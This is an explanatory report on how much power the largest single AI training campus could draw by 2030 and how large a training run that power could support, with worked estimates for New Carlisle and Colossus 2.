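# How much power a single AI training campus could draw by 2030, and how large a training run it would allow

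## What counts as the power of one campus

An AI training campus is a group of data-center buildings, close together and under one owner or operator, filled with specialized chips for training large AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. This takes so many chips that the biggest campuses now need as much electricity as a city. In November 2026 the largest had about 1 gigawatt of capacity for its computing equipment. How much larger a campus can get by 2030 depends largely on how much power its builders can bring to one site, and that power limits the size of the training run it could support.

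Published power figures for the same campus can differ by a factor of two and all be correct, because one covers only the computers, another includes the cooling, and a third describes buildings that will not exist until 2028.

### Watts, watt-hours and the route to a campus

Power, measured in watts, is the rate of electricity use at a given moment, while energy, measured in watt-hours, is the amount used over a stretch of time. *Measuring electricity*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 200 watt-hours when left on for five hours. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. The size of a campus is measured in watts because its lines and transformers have to carry the load at the busiest moment, however little it uses at other times.

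One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is also roughly what Seattle consumes on average, since the city's 9 million or so megawatt-hours a year average about 1 GW. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, makes this calculation in *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts Seattle's peak at about 1.7 GW, so "as much power as Seattle" can mean either about 1 GW or about 1.7 GW. The same article puts the capacity of the largest US power plant at around 7 GW.

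Generators produce electricity at between 2,300 and 24,000 volts, according to *How Transmission Works* (2024), a fact sheet from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Transformers beside the power plant raise the voltage to 100,000 volts or more for long-distance transmission, because at high voltage the same power needs less current and the wires lose less of it as heat. Transformers at a substation near the customer lower the voltage again. Houses get their power through a further local network of poles and small transformers, but a campus of this size connects directly to the transmission system through its own substations.

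PJM's *TEAC* (2024), a set of planning slides from October 2024, shows what such a connection involves. A customer had asked for 1,100 MW near New Carlisle, Indiana, with first service by December 15, 2026. The utility, American Electric Power, proposed connecting two new 345,000-volt stations to existing transmission lines and running six short lines from each station to the customer's own. The estimated cost, including upgrades elsewhere on the network, was about $185 million. PJM did not name the customer, but it was very probably Amazon, because ABC57's *The Silicon Prairie*, a local television report, described two substations under construction at Amazon's data-center complex in New Carlisle.

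### Where a campus ends

Epoch AI treats buildings as one site if they are near each other, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. It sets no hard limit on distance, but the rule of thumb is less than 10 km. The buildings need not be networked together, so a campus in this sense may not work as a single machine.

Company names and announcements often cover more than one campus. New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's cluster for the AI developer Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Rainier spreads across three states. Amazon has also announced 2.4 GW of data-center capacity for northern Indiana. It described this capacity as an addition, at new sites, to its earlier investment in the county, so 2.4 GW is not the size of the New Carlisle campus.

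### From the chip to the meter

IT power is the electrical capacity available to chips, servers and networking. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, and is what the grid connection or on-site power plant has to supply. The ratio between them is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

facility power = IT power × PUE

Operators usually report PUE as an annual average, which can be very low. Google's was 1.09 in 2025. But the grid connection has to cover the hottest afternoon, when cooling uses the most power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore uses a peak PUE, the facility's full capacity divided by its IT capacity, with a default of 1.2 for Amazon and Google and 1.4 for most others.

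Some companies quote a number smaller than IT power. SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus 2 campus in Memphis, Tennessee, said in a stock-market filing that the first cluster there has "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as the power of the servers alone. Adding Epoch's standard 14% for the remaining computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power for the same machines, and a peak PUE of 1.4 would raise that to about 335 MW at the meter.

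Epoch AI puts average power use at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The International Energy Agency reports that server load in AI data centers also repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Average use is the right figure for energy bills and emissions, but peak capacity is the relevant one for how large a campus can get. From here on, "power" means capacity unless it is described as average.

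### Announced, contracted, under construction, operational

A planned campus passes through several stages before it can train anything. An announced campus is a stated intention, sometimes with no land or power secured. A contracted campus has signed agreements, most importantly with a utility or another power supplier. Once construction starts, it can be seen in satellite images. Operational capacity is the power the site can draw today.

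Much of the power that developers announce never comes into use. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their projected power. Uptime concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in active use. This figure leaves out the power used by campuses that are built but fall short of their target, so it may be somewhat too low even on Uptime's own assumptions.

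### Measuring the computing

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for a recent frontier model. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip or campus computes.

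Campuses use different chips, so Epoch AI converts their computing speed into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in training. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, has about 818,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.62 × 10^21 operations per second. A campus with more power does not always have more computing capacity. In early November 2026, Colossus 2 had an estimated 946 MW of IT power, less than New Carlisle, but about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, because its newer Nvidia chips do more work per watt.

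No training run reaches peak speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A run's utilization is the share of peak speed it achieves. New Carlisle would perform 10^26 operations in about 17 hours at peak speed, but would need two and a half days at an assumed utilization of 30%. Companies also normally use some of a campus's chips for experiments and for answering users, so a training run calculated from the campus's full power is the largest the campus could support, not a prediction of what its owner will do.

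Developers prefer to train in one place because a slow connection between two groups of chips can hold up all the rest. Each group processes its own portion of the data and computes how the model should change, and the groups must then combine their results before the next step can begin. A training run repeats this process many times. According to Epoch AI, links between data centers also introduce more points of failure.

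Training across several sites is still possible, and it lets a company use spare power wherever it finds it. An October 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* outlined a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart, but predicted that developers would probably build multi-gigawatt campuses first. The power of the largest campus therefore limits only training at a single site, which is the simplest way to train a model.

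### One campus, several figures

The power figure for the New Carlisle campus depends on whether it covers IT equipment or the whole facility, and whether it includes planned buildings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, 2026, ranked the campus first in the world with about 1,037 MW of IT power. At Amazon's default peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 1,240 MW of facility power. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* shows the campus growing from 18 operational buildings to 32 by March 2028, with 1,925 MW of IT power, or about 2,310 MW of facility power.

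The press figure for Amazon's Indiana campus is 2.2 GW. Karen Weise and Cade Metz reported it in the *New York Times* in June 2025, in an article excerpted by New Savanna's *Amazon's new power-hogging data center in Indiana is super-mega-giant-sized* (2025). DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) repeated it as what the site "will ultimately draw" with 30 buildings. The figure is consistent with the planned facility power and is more than twice the IT power available in November 2026. The DataCenterNews article also called the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when, by Epoch AI's count, seven buildings were running on 398 MW.

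| Figure for New Carlisle | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,037 MW | IT power, November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| about 1,240 MW | Facility power, November 2026 | IT power × 1.2 |
| 1,925 MW | IT power planned for March 2028 | Epoch AI |
| about 2,310 MW | Facility power planned for March 2028 | IT power × 1.2 |
| 2,200 MW | Eventual draw of the whole site | DataCenterNews |
| 1,100 MW | One request for grid service in the area | PJM |

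If the customer was Amazon, the 1,100 MW request cannot be the campus's whole supply. The request was for service starting in December 2026, when seven of the buildings had already been running for almost 18 months, so the campus must have had an earlier source of power.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its estimates of operational dates to be within six months of the true date, 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, the power range is roughly 740 to 1,450 MW. The most recent step is among the less certain ones. A satellite image from June 2026 showed buildings 17 and 18 with roofs on but the equipment around them unfinished, and the analysts estimated an opening date of October 19 using a rule of thumb for how long such work takes. The dates have held up reasonably well so far. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published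 by Epoch AI in November 2025, forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026. The later timeline shows it doing so in March.

The margin of error also makes rankings uncertain. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved New Carlisle into second place. The two estimates differ by 20%, but each could be off by 40%, so New Carlisle may still be the larger campus. It is much more certain that the record was around 1 GW of IT power in late 2026.

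### What "by 2030" means

Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at one campus has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. If the largest campus had 3 GW on January 1, 2030, and that pace continued, the record would be almost 7 GW by December 31. Two forecasters who agreed about chips, grids and construction could therefore differ by more than a factor of two if one read "by 2030" as the start of the year and the other as the end. The gap would be smaller at 1.5-fold growth a year, the pace that campuses now under construction suggest, but 3 GW in January would still become 4.5 GW in December.

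The date for the estimate is therefore December 31, 2030, and the quantity is the operational IT power of the largest single campus on that day. The steps are:

1. Convert IT power into the FLOP of the largest training run it could support.
2. Measure the campuses that already run and the growth of the record.
3. Discount announced campuses and the load requests in utility forecasts.
4. Check how soon a campus can get a grid connection, and how much power the transmission lines can deliver to one site.
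5. Allow for campuses that accept occasional power cuts in return for an earlier connection, and for sites outside the United States.
6. Compare the result with earlier industrial loads of a gigawatt or more.
7. Forecast the largest campus and its largest training run.

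## Converting a campus's power into training FLOP

The largest training run a campus could support depends on how fast its chips compute and how long the run lasts. Starting from facility power, the calculation is:

training FLOP = (facility power / PUE) × peak FLOP/s per IT watt × utilization × share of the campus used × seconds of training

Dividing the campus's power by PUE gives its IT power, and multiplying that by peak speed per watt gives the peak speed of the whole campus. Multiplying the peak speed by utilization and by the fraction of the campus used gives the actual speed of the run. Multiplying that speed by the run's length in seconds, which is 8.64 million for a 100-day run, gives the total training FLOP. The PUE step is unnecessary if a source already gives IT power, as Epoch AI's campus estimates do.

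| Input | Where to find it | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | Grid requests, permits, company statements | Depends on the campus |
| PUE at peak | Cooling design, or Epoch AI's defaults | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Peak 8-bit FLOP/s per IT watt | Chip data sheets, combined with server power | 1.6 to 2.3 × 10^12 for the two largest campuses of 2026; about 5 to 7 × 10^12 for Nvidia's newest chips |
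| Utilization | Technical reports on past models | 30 to 40%, perhaps less in 8-bit training |
| Share of the campus used | Rarely public | Up to 100% |
| Length of the run | Technical reports, news of start dates | 70 to 200 days |

### From the meter to the chips

Less than half of the power that enters an AI data center reaches the AI chips. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated where the rest goes at peak operation, using specifications for Nvidia's GB200 system. For every watt of chip power, a server needs 1.53 watts in total, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and networking. Switches between servers and other shared IT equipment multiply this by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by another 1.4:

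1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

The chips therefore account for about 41% of facility power, the rest of the servers for 22%, and cooling and losses for about 29%. Epoch AI uses a rounder multiplier of 2.5 in its estimate of the power needed by all the world's AI chips.

A chip's data sheet gives the rated power of the chip alone, so dividing the chip's speed by that power overstates how much computation a campus can do per watt. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 1,400 W for a GB300 chip and a peak of 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^12 per watt. According to Epoch AI's reading of SpaceX's filing on Colossus 2, the campus has 220 MW of server power for 110,000 of these chips. That is 2,000 W per chip, or 2,280 W with the other IT equipment, which lowers the peak speed to 2.2 × 10^12 operations per second per IT watt. Using the chip's rated power would therefore overstate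 the campus's speed by about 60%.

Careful conversions also differ somewhat. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 draws 2,120 W in total, including its share of cooling, which is less than the SpaceX numbers imply even without cooling. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is a report by EPRI, the US electric utilities' research institute, with graphs by Epoch AI. It estimates that a server draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, while Epoch uses a factor of 1.53.

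### Number formats and advertised speeds

Computers round each number to fit a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding. Chips also compute faster with fewer bits, usually about twice as fast each time the number of bits is halved. A chip therefore has several peak speeds, and companies tend to advertise the highest.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | – |
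| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |
| Google Ironwood | – | 4.6 | – |
| Google TPU 8t | – | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | – | 2.5 | – |

*Peak speed per chip without sparsity, in units of 10^15 FLOP/s.*

Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives 42.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a group of 9,216 Ironwood chips, or 4.6 × 10^15 per chip. For the newer TPU 8t, Google's chip for large-scale training, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give only the 4-bit speed, 12.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They say that 4-bit numbers double the throughput, so the 8-bit speed should be about half that. At 8 bits, the TPU 8t is therefore about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood; comparing its 4-bit speed with Ironwood's 8-bit speed would give 2.7 times. The same article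 gives over 1,700 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of 134,000 chips, which is only possible in 4-bit arithmetic.

Sparsity is another source of doubled figures. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two out of every four values if those two are zero, which doubles the theoretical speed. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), nobody used the original version because developers would have had to remove half of the model's weights and retrain it. Rubin can instead drop values as the model runs, but Nvidia has published no data on how much this reduces accuracy. For training estimates, Epoch AI halves any peak speed that assumes sparsity (the "sparse" figure) to get the "dense" figure.

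Nvidia lists the GB200 "superchip" at 20 × 10^15 8-bit FLOP/s. That is a sparse figure for two AI chips, so the dense speed of one chip is only a quarter as high, at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Comparing a sparse figure with a dense one can also understate the gain between generations. Nvidia's figure for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, 720 × 10^15 8-bit FLOP/s, is sparse, while its figure for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, 1,260 × 10^15, is dense. The listed figure for the Rubin rack is 1.75 times that for the GB300 rack, but its dense speed is 3.5 times as high.

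### Which format to count in

The number of operations in a training run depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, not the number format. Training in 8 bits instead of 16 lets a campus finish a run with up to twice as many FLOP in the same time. But coarser rounding can make each operation less useful, so FLOP totals in different formats are not quite comparable.

EPRI wrote in August 2025 that most recent models had been trained in 16 bits and that a switch to 8 bits was likely soon. Epoch AI writes in its current methodology that, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. Developers probably made the switch over the past year, although the leading ones publish little about how they train.

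Developers can also mix formats, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its V3 model, but even a small share of 16-bit operations can slow a run considerably. Suppose a run does 80% of its operations in 8 bits and 20% in 16 bits. On Blackwell chips, where 16-bit operations take twice as long, the run takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 times as long as it would entirely in 8 bits. On Rubin, whose 16-bit speed is less than a quarter of its 8-bit speed, it takes about 1.7 times as long. Developers can therefore get the full benefit of Rubin's high 8-bit peak only if they do nearly everything in 8 bits or fewer.

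Chip makers are preparing for 4-bit training. Nvidia publishes a separate 4-bit training speed for Rubin, the TPU 8t computes in 4 bits directly, and Trainium3 supports a 4-bit format. These specifications don't show that developers can train a frontier model in 4 bits without losing quality, so all the worked examples below use 8-bit operations. Training entirely in 4 bits would at most double the results on chips like Rubin.

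### Computing per watt, now and in 2030

The two largest campuses of late 2026 differ considerably in computing per watt. Colossus 2 can perform 2.20 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second on 946 MW of IT power, or 2.3 × 10^12 per watt. New Carlisle can perform 1.62 × 10^21 on 1,037 MW, or 1.6 × 10^12 per watt. New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips are closer in efficiency to Nvidia's previous generation, such as the H100. SemiAnalysis lists Trainium2 at about 500 W and 0.667 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s, which is 1.3 × 10^12 per chip watt. The H100 reached 1.4 × 10^12 by the same measure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

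Rubin delivers much more computation per watt. Nvidia's specification for a 100 MW site has 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined 700 × 10^18 8-bit FLOP/s, or 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. That is probably optimistic, because it allows only 2,500 W per chip, or 180 kW for a rack of 72. The trade site Hashrate Index puts the rack's power at about 190 kW in its lower-power setting and 230 kW at full performance. Adding Epoch's 14% for other IT equipment to Hashrate Index's figures gives 4.8 to 5.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s per IT watt, still more than twice the average at Colossus 2.

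A figure for Amazon's and Google's new chips is harder to work out because the companies publish relative gains instead of power. The TPU 8t has "up to 2x" the performance per watt of Ironwood, but Gupta and Mugazambi do not specify the number format, which matters because they may have compared 4-bit with 8-bit performance. Trainium3 has 2.52 × 10^15 8-bit FLOP/s per chip, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). A full system of these chips has up to 4.4 times the performance of its predecessor and 4 times the performance per watt, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*.

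If both of Amazon's multiples applied to training, the new system would use 10% more power than the old one with more than twice as many chips, so each chip would draw about half as much power as a Trainium2. This is unlikely for a much faster chip. The fourfold efficiency gain more likely applies to answering users' queries, so it would be a mistake to multiply New Carlisle's efficiency by four. For the next generation, Trainium4, IT Brief New Zealand reports that Amazon promises at least three times the 8-bit performance and six times the 4-bit performance, again without a power figure.

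Estimates of the long-run trend range from 26% to 40% a year. The higher figure comes from nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, and EPRI gives it a confidence interval of 30 to 60%. The lower figure comes from 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023, with an interval of 23 to 29%. EPRI considers the larger set more statistically robust but possibly less representative of the chips AI developers buy. Epoch AI currently uses roughly 40%.

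The last three Nvidia generations fit inside that range. The H100 had about 1.6 × 10^12 8-bit FLOP/s per IT watt, based on Epoch's 2024 figure of 1,700 W per chip with cooling removed at a PUE of 1.4. Rubin's 4.8 to 5.8 × 10^12 is 3 to 3.6 times as high, a gain of 31 to 37% a year over about four years. Most of the improvement came with Rubin. Blackwell's figure was about 1.4 times the H100's, and the GB300 has no more 8-bit speed than the GB200 despite using more power.

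Much of Rubin's gain is also limited to shorter number formats. At 16 bits, Rubin does 1.3 to 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt of rack power, compared with about 1.25 × 10^12 for the GB300. Ibarra and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the 8-bit and 4-bit throughput of the circuits that do most AI computation. The 40% trend in Epoch AI's 2024 article is for 16-bit numbers, so it does not directly measure the quantity in the formula. The trend in 8-bit efficiency has held so far, but it could slow if chip makers run out of shorter formats to speed up.

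### Utilization, share and length of the run

EPRI gives 30 to 40% as the typical utilization of an AI training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, fits that range. Its training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI gives the run's length as 72 days. At 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s each, the chips could have done 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so utilization was 40%. EPRI puts the run at 90 days, which would lower utilization to 32%.

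Utilization is a percentage of a particular peak speed. Measured against the H100's 8-bit peak, the same run would have achieved only 16 to 20%. Applying 30 to 40% to an 8-bit peak assumes that developers get the full speedup from the shorter format, but EPRI warns that utilization could fall. The 35% in the examples below may therefore be somewhat high for 8-bit training.

The share of a campus used for one run is the hardest input to observe. A developer could devote the whole site to one run, but SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor (a maker of AI coding software) share Colossus 2. Ostrovsky cites estimates that final training runs made up less than 25% of research and development computing at each of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. These are shares of each company's total over time, not of the chips in use on a campus at once, but they suggest that a run using a full campus would be unusual. The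 worked examples assume a share of 100% unless stated otherwise.

Most frontier runs with a known length lasted around 100 days. EPRI lists 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, perhaps 120 for Grok 3, and 180 for Falcon-180B, the longest disclosed among recent large models. Runs have lengthened by about 26% a year since 2010, and by about 50% a year among frontier models since 2018, but this cannot go on for long. Beyond a certain run length, a developer who starts later can finish at the same time with a better model by using better chips and algorithms. EPRI cites research that puts this limit at 14 to 15 months. Competition makes developers stop well before then, and EPRI expects run lengths to grow by only 10 to 20% a year, which would mean runs of about 200 days in 2030.

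### Colossus 2 in 2026

With the whole of Colossus 2, 35% utilization and 100 days, the formula gives:

946 × 10^6 W × 2.33 × 10^12 FLOP/s per W × 0.35 × 1 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 7 × 10^27 FLOP

The computing speed in this example is more certain than the power because it comes from a disclosed chip count. SpaceX disclosed about 440,000 chips in three groups, which at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each total 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When the chips are unknown, Epoch AI estimates their number from the power. It assumes that the owner installed the chips it had bought a quarter earlier, and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs. Epoch's later estimate of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2 would raise the training total to about 9 × 10^27 FLOP if the added chips are equally efficient.

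The largest known training run as of July 2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 could support a run about 13 times as large. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, before Colossus 2 had any working chips, and the campus only reached its present size in June 2026. One of the three users with a third of the site for 100 days could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

### The 2024 estimate for 2030

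In 2024 Epoch AI made an influential estimate of how large a training run could be in 2030. It used the formula in reverse, calculating the power a run would need from its size. It started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. An H100 is rated at 700 W, but servers, networking and cooling bring the total to 1,700 W per chip, so the run needed 27 MW. If training runs kept growing about 4 times a year, the largest in 2030 would be 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 5,000 times as large as Llama's.

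Power would not have to grow as much as compute, for three reasons. If chip efficiency improves by a factor of 1.28 a year, chips would be about 4 times as efficient by 2030. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would give another factor of 2. Runs would also be 3 times as long, so the same work would need a third of the power. Together these gains come to a factor of 24, so a run with 5,000 times the compute of the Llama run would need about 200 times its power, or roughly 6 GW.

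The report also concluded that campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely possible by 2030, enough for runs of 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Scaling up from Llama's run roughly reproduces both ends. One gigawatt is 37 times Llama's 27 MW. With chips 4 times as efficient and 8-bit training, a two-month run at that power comes to 1 × 10^28 FLOP. Under the same assumptions, 5 GW for 300 days gives about 2.5 × 10^29. Power and run length each differ by a factor of five between the two ends, so they contribute equally to the range's width.

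Several of those inputs have changed:

- Developers have already taken much or all of the gain from 8-bit training. A forecast that starts from the 8-bit speed of a 2026 campus must not add another factor of 2 for it.
- The 1 GW campus has arrived. At a PUE of 1.4, the 946 MW at Colossus 2 corresponds to about 1.3 GW of facility power.
- Chips have improved by more than the report's 28% a year if one measures from the H100 to Rubin, but by less if one stops at the Blackwell chips that make up Colossus 2.
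- EPRI's slower growth in run length makes 300 days look long for 2030.

EPRI applies the same relationship to growth rates. If training FLOP grows 4 times a year, run length 1.26 times and efficiency 1.4 times, power must grow 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27 times a year. EPRI cautions that these rates depend on one another, since developers may respond to better chips by training larger models instead of using less power. This matters less when the calculation starts from power, because better chips then produce more FLOP from the same campus.

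### A 5 GW campus in 2030

Suppose a campus has 5 GW of facility power at the end of 2030 and a PUE of 1.2, which leaves 4.17 GW for IT equipment. If computing per watt grows from the Colossus 2 level by 1.4 times a year for four years, it reaches 2.33 × 10^12 × 1.4^4 = 8.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 35% utilization, a 180-day run on the whole campus comes to:

4.17 × 10^9 × 8.9 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 1.56 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

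If computing per watt grows 1.28 times a year, it reaches only 6.2 × 10^12, and the training run reaches 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP. The main result is close to what the 2024 calculation gives for 5 GW, but this is partly because the more efficient chips assumed here offset the much shorter run.

The efficiency figure has to describe the whole campus, and a campus that takes several years to fill will contain several generations of chips. If the owner adds equal amounts of power in each of four years while chip efficiency grows 1.4 times a year, the finished campus has 65% of the speed it would have if all its chips were the newest. Mixed hardware also makes it harder to use the entire site for one run, because the slower chips can delay the faster ones.

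For the 5 GW example, the assumed 8.9 × 10^12 already allows for this. A campus might start with Rubin chips in 2027, at about 5.3 × 10^12 per IT watt, and add equal amounts of power each year until 2030. Its average would then be 8.0 × 10^12 if new chips improved by a factor of 1.28 a year, or 9.4 × 10^12 if they improved by a factor of 1.4. The base case is therefore reasonable for a campus built up gradually, but low for one filled in 2030 with the latest chips.

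The next table changes one input at a time. It omits power because training FLOP is proportional to it.

| Change from the base case | Training run, 8-bit FLOP |
|---|---|
| Base case: 5 GW, PUE 1.2, efficiency growth of 1.4 times a year, 35% utilization, 180 days, whole campus | 2.0 × 10^29 |
| Efficiency grows 1.28 times a year | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| All chips as efficient as Rubin (5.3 × 10^12 per IT watt) | 1.2 × 10^29 |
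| All chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 | 5 × 10^28 |
| PUE of 1.4 | 1.7 × 10^29 |
| Utilization of 25% | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| Utilization of 40% | 2.3 × 10^29 |
| 100-day run | 1.1 × 10^29 |
| 300-day run | 3.4 × 10^29 |
| Half of the campus | 1.0 × 10^29 |

PUE makes little difference. The length of the run and the share of the campus it uses matter more, and the developer chooses both, so better information about chips or the grid would not settle them. For a 5 GW campus, combining a PUE of 1.4, slower efficiency growth, 25% utilization, and 100 days on half of the campus gives 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP. Using the whole campus for 300 days at 40% utilization, with the other inputs as in the base case, gives 3.9 × 10^29 FLOP, about 16 times as much.

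## Measuring the campuses that already run, 2024 to 2026

The formula for training FLOP starts with a campus's power, which owners rarely publish for a given site and date. Outsiders have to infer it from satellite images, permits, chip counts and company filings. Any estimate for 2030 depends on these measurements and on how fast the largest measured power has grown.

### How outsiders estimate a campus's power

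An outsider has to find a campus before measuring it. Microsoft confirmed the town but not the address of its new site near Atlanta, so the newspaper covering it turned to permit records, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Public directories of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

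Once the site is known, heat is the most useful clue to its size. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and at most AI sites the equipment that removes it stands outdoors, where satellites can see it. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

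IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead term allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the coolers must also remove.

Images of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow through the towers listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, implies about 212 MW. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of it. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes much larger errors. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower formula to the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW for a building that it now puts at 369 MW.

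Air-quality permits provide another estimate of a campus's power. Data centers need them for their backup diesel generators, and the applications often list each generator's capacity. Owners have traditionally bought enough backup for the site's peak load, but some of the largest AI campuses now have much less, so generator capacity can understate their power. Permits also describe plans, which owners can change.

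The most reliable method multiplies the number of chips by the IT power each one needs, but it requires a chip count. This method matters most at New Carlisle, where the cooling model does not work because Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling fans. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. At 500 W per chip, with Epoch AI's combined multiplier of 1.74 for servers and other IT equipment, they would need about 435 MW. Epoch estimated the campus at 398 MW.

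The date a building started operating is often harder to determine than how much power it can use. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Analysts also look for parked cars, leftover construction material and company announcements. For Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, they had infrared drone video. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the video from August 31, 2026 showed hot roof vents on four of six tent-like buildings. Turbines making up about 69% of the adjacent power plant's capacity were running, close to the 67% expected if four of six buildings were in use.

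### Colossus 2, from cleared land to 946 MW

Colossus 2 is the best test of these methods because its owner later disclosed the numbers. By February 28, 2025, workers were clearing land next to an existing building in Memphis. On September 8, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, but the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi were not fully connected. They appeared to be connected by October 19, which Epoch uses as the start of operation, at 239 MW of IT power.

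According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), Epoch AI had found only about 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2, too little to run 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. Elon Musk was presenting the campus in January 2026 as a 1 GW site with that many chips.

SpaceX's filing appeared later that year. Adding the usual 14% to the cumulative server power of its three groups of chips gives the sequence that Epoch AI now uses:

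| Chips added | Server power added | Total IT power | Estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 239 MW | October 19, 2025 |
| 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 490 MW | April 6, 2026 |
| at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | 946 MW | June 15, 2026 |

The filing supports the January objection. At that point the campus was running only its first group, and the cooling for the second was still being built. By Epoch's estimates, the campus did not pass 550,000 chips until sometime between June and the end of November.

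The 946 MW figure is less certain than the two before it. SpaceX described the last group of chips as its "next phase of expansion", so the filing does not show when, or whether, they were running. Epoch AI inferred their status from the equipment on site in June, which included enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW. Both are below 946 MW but well within the margin of error.

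### The record and its growth

Epoch AI calculates growth in the size of the largest campus from the dates on which a site overtook all earlier ones. Among the 86 sites on its list, this happened six times between August 2024 and June 2026, and twice more by the end of November.

| Date | Largest campus | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
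| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| By November 30, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW |

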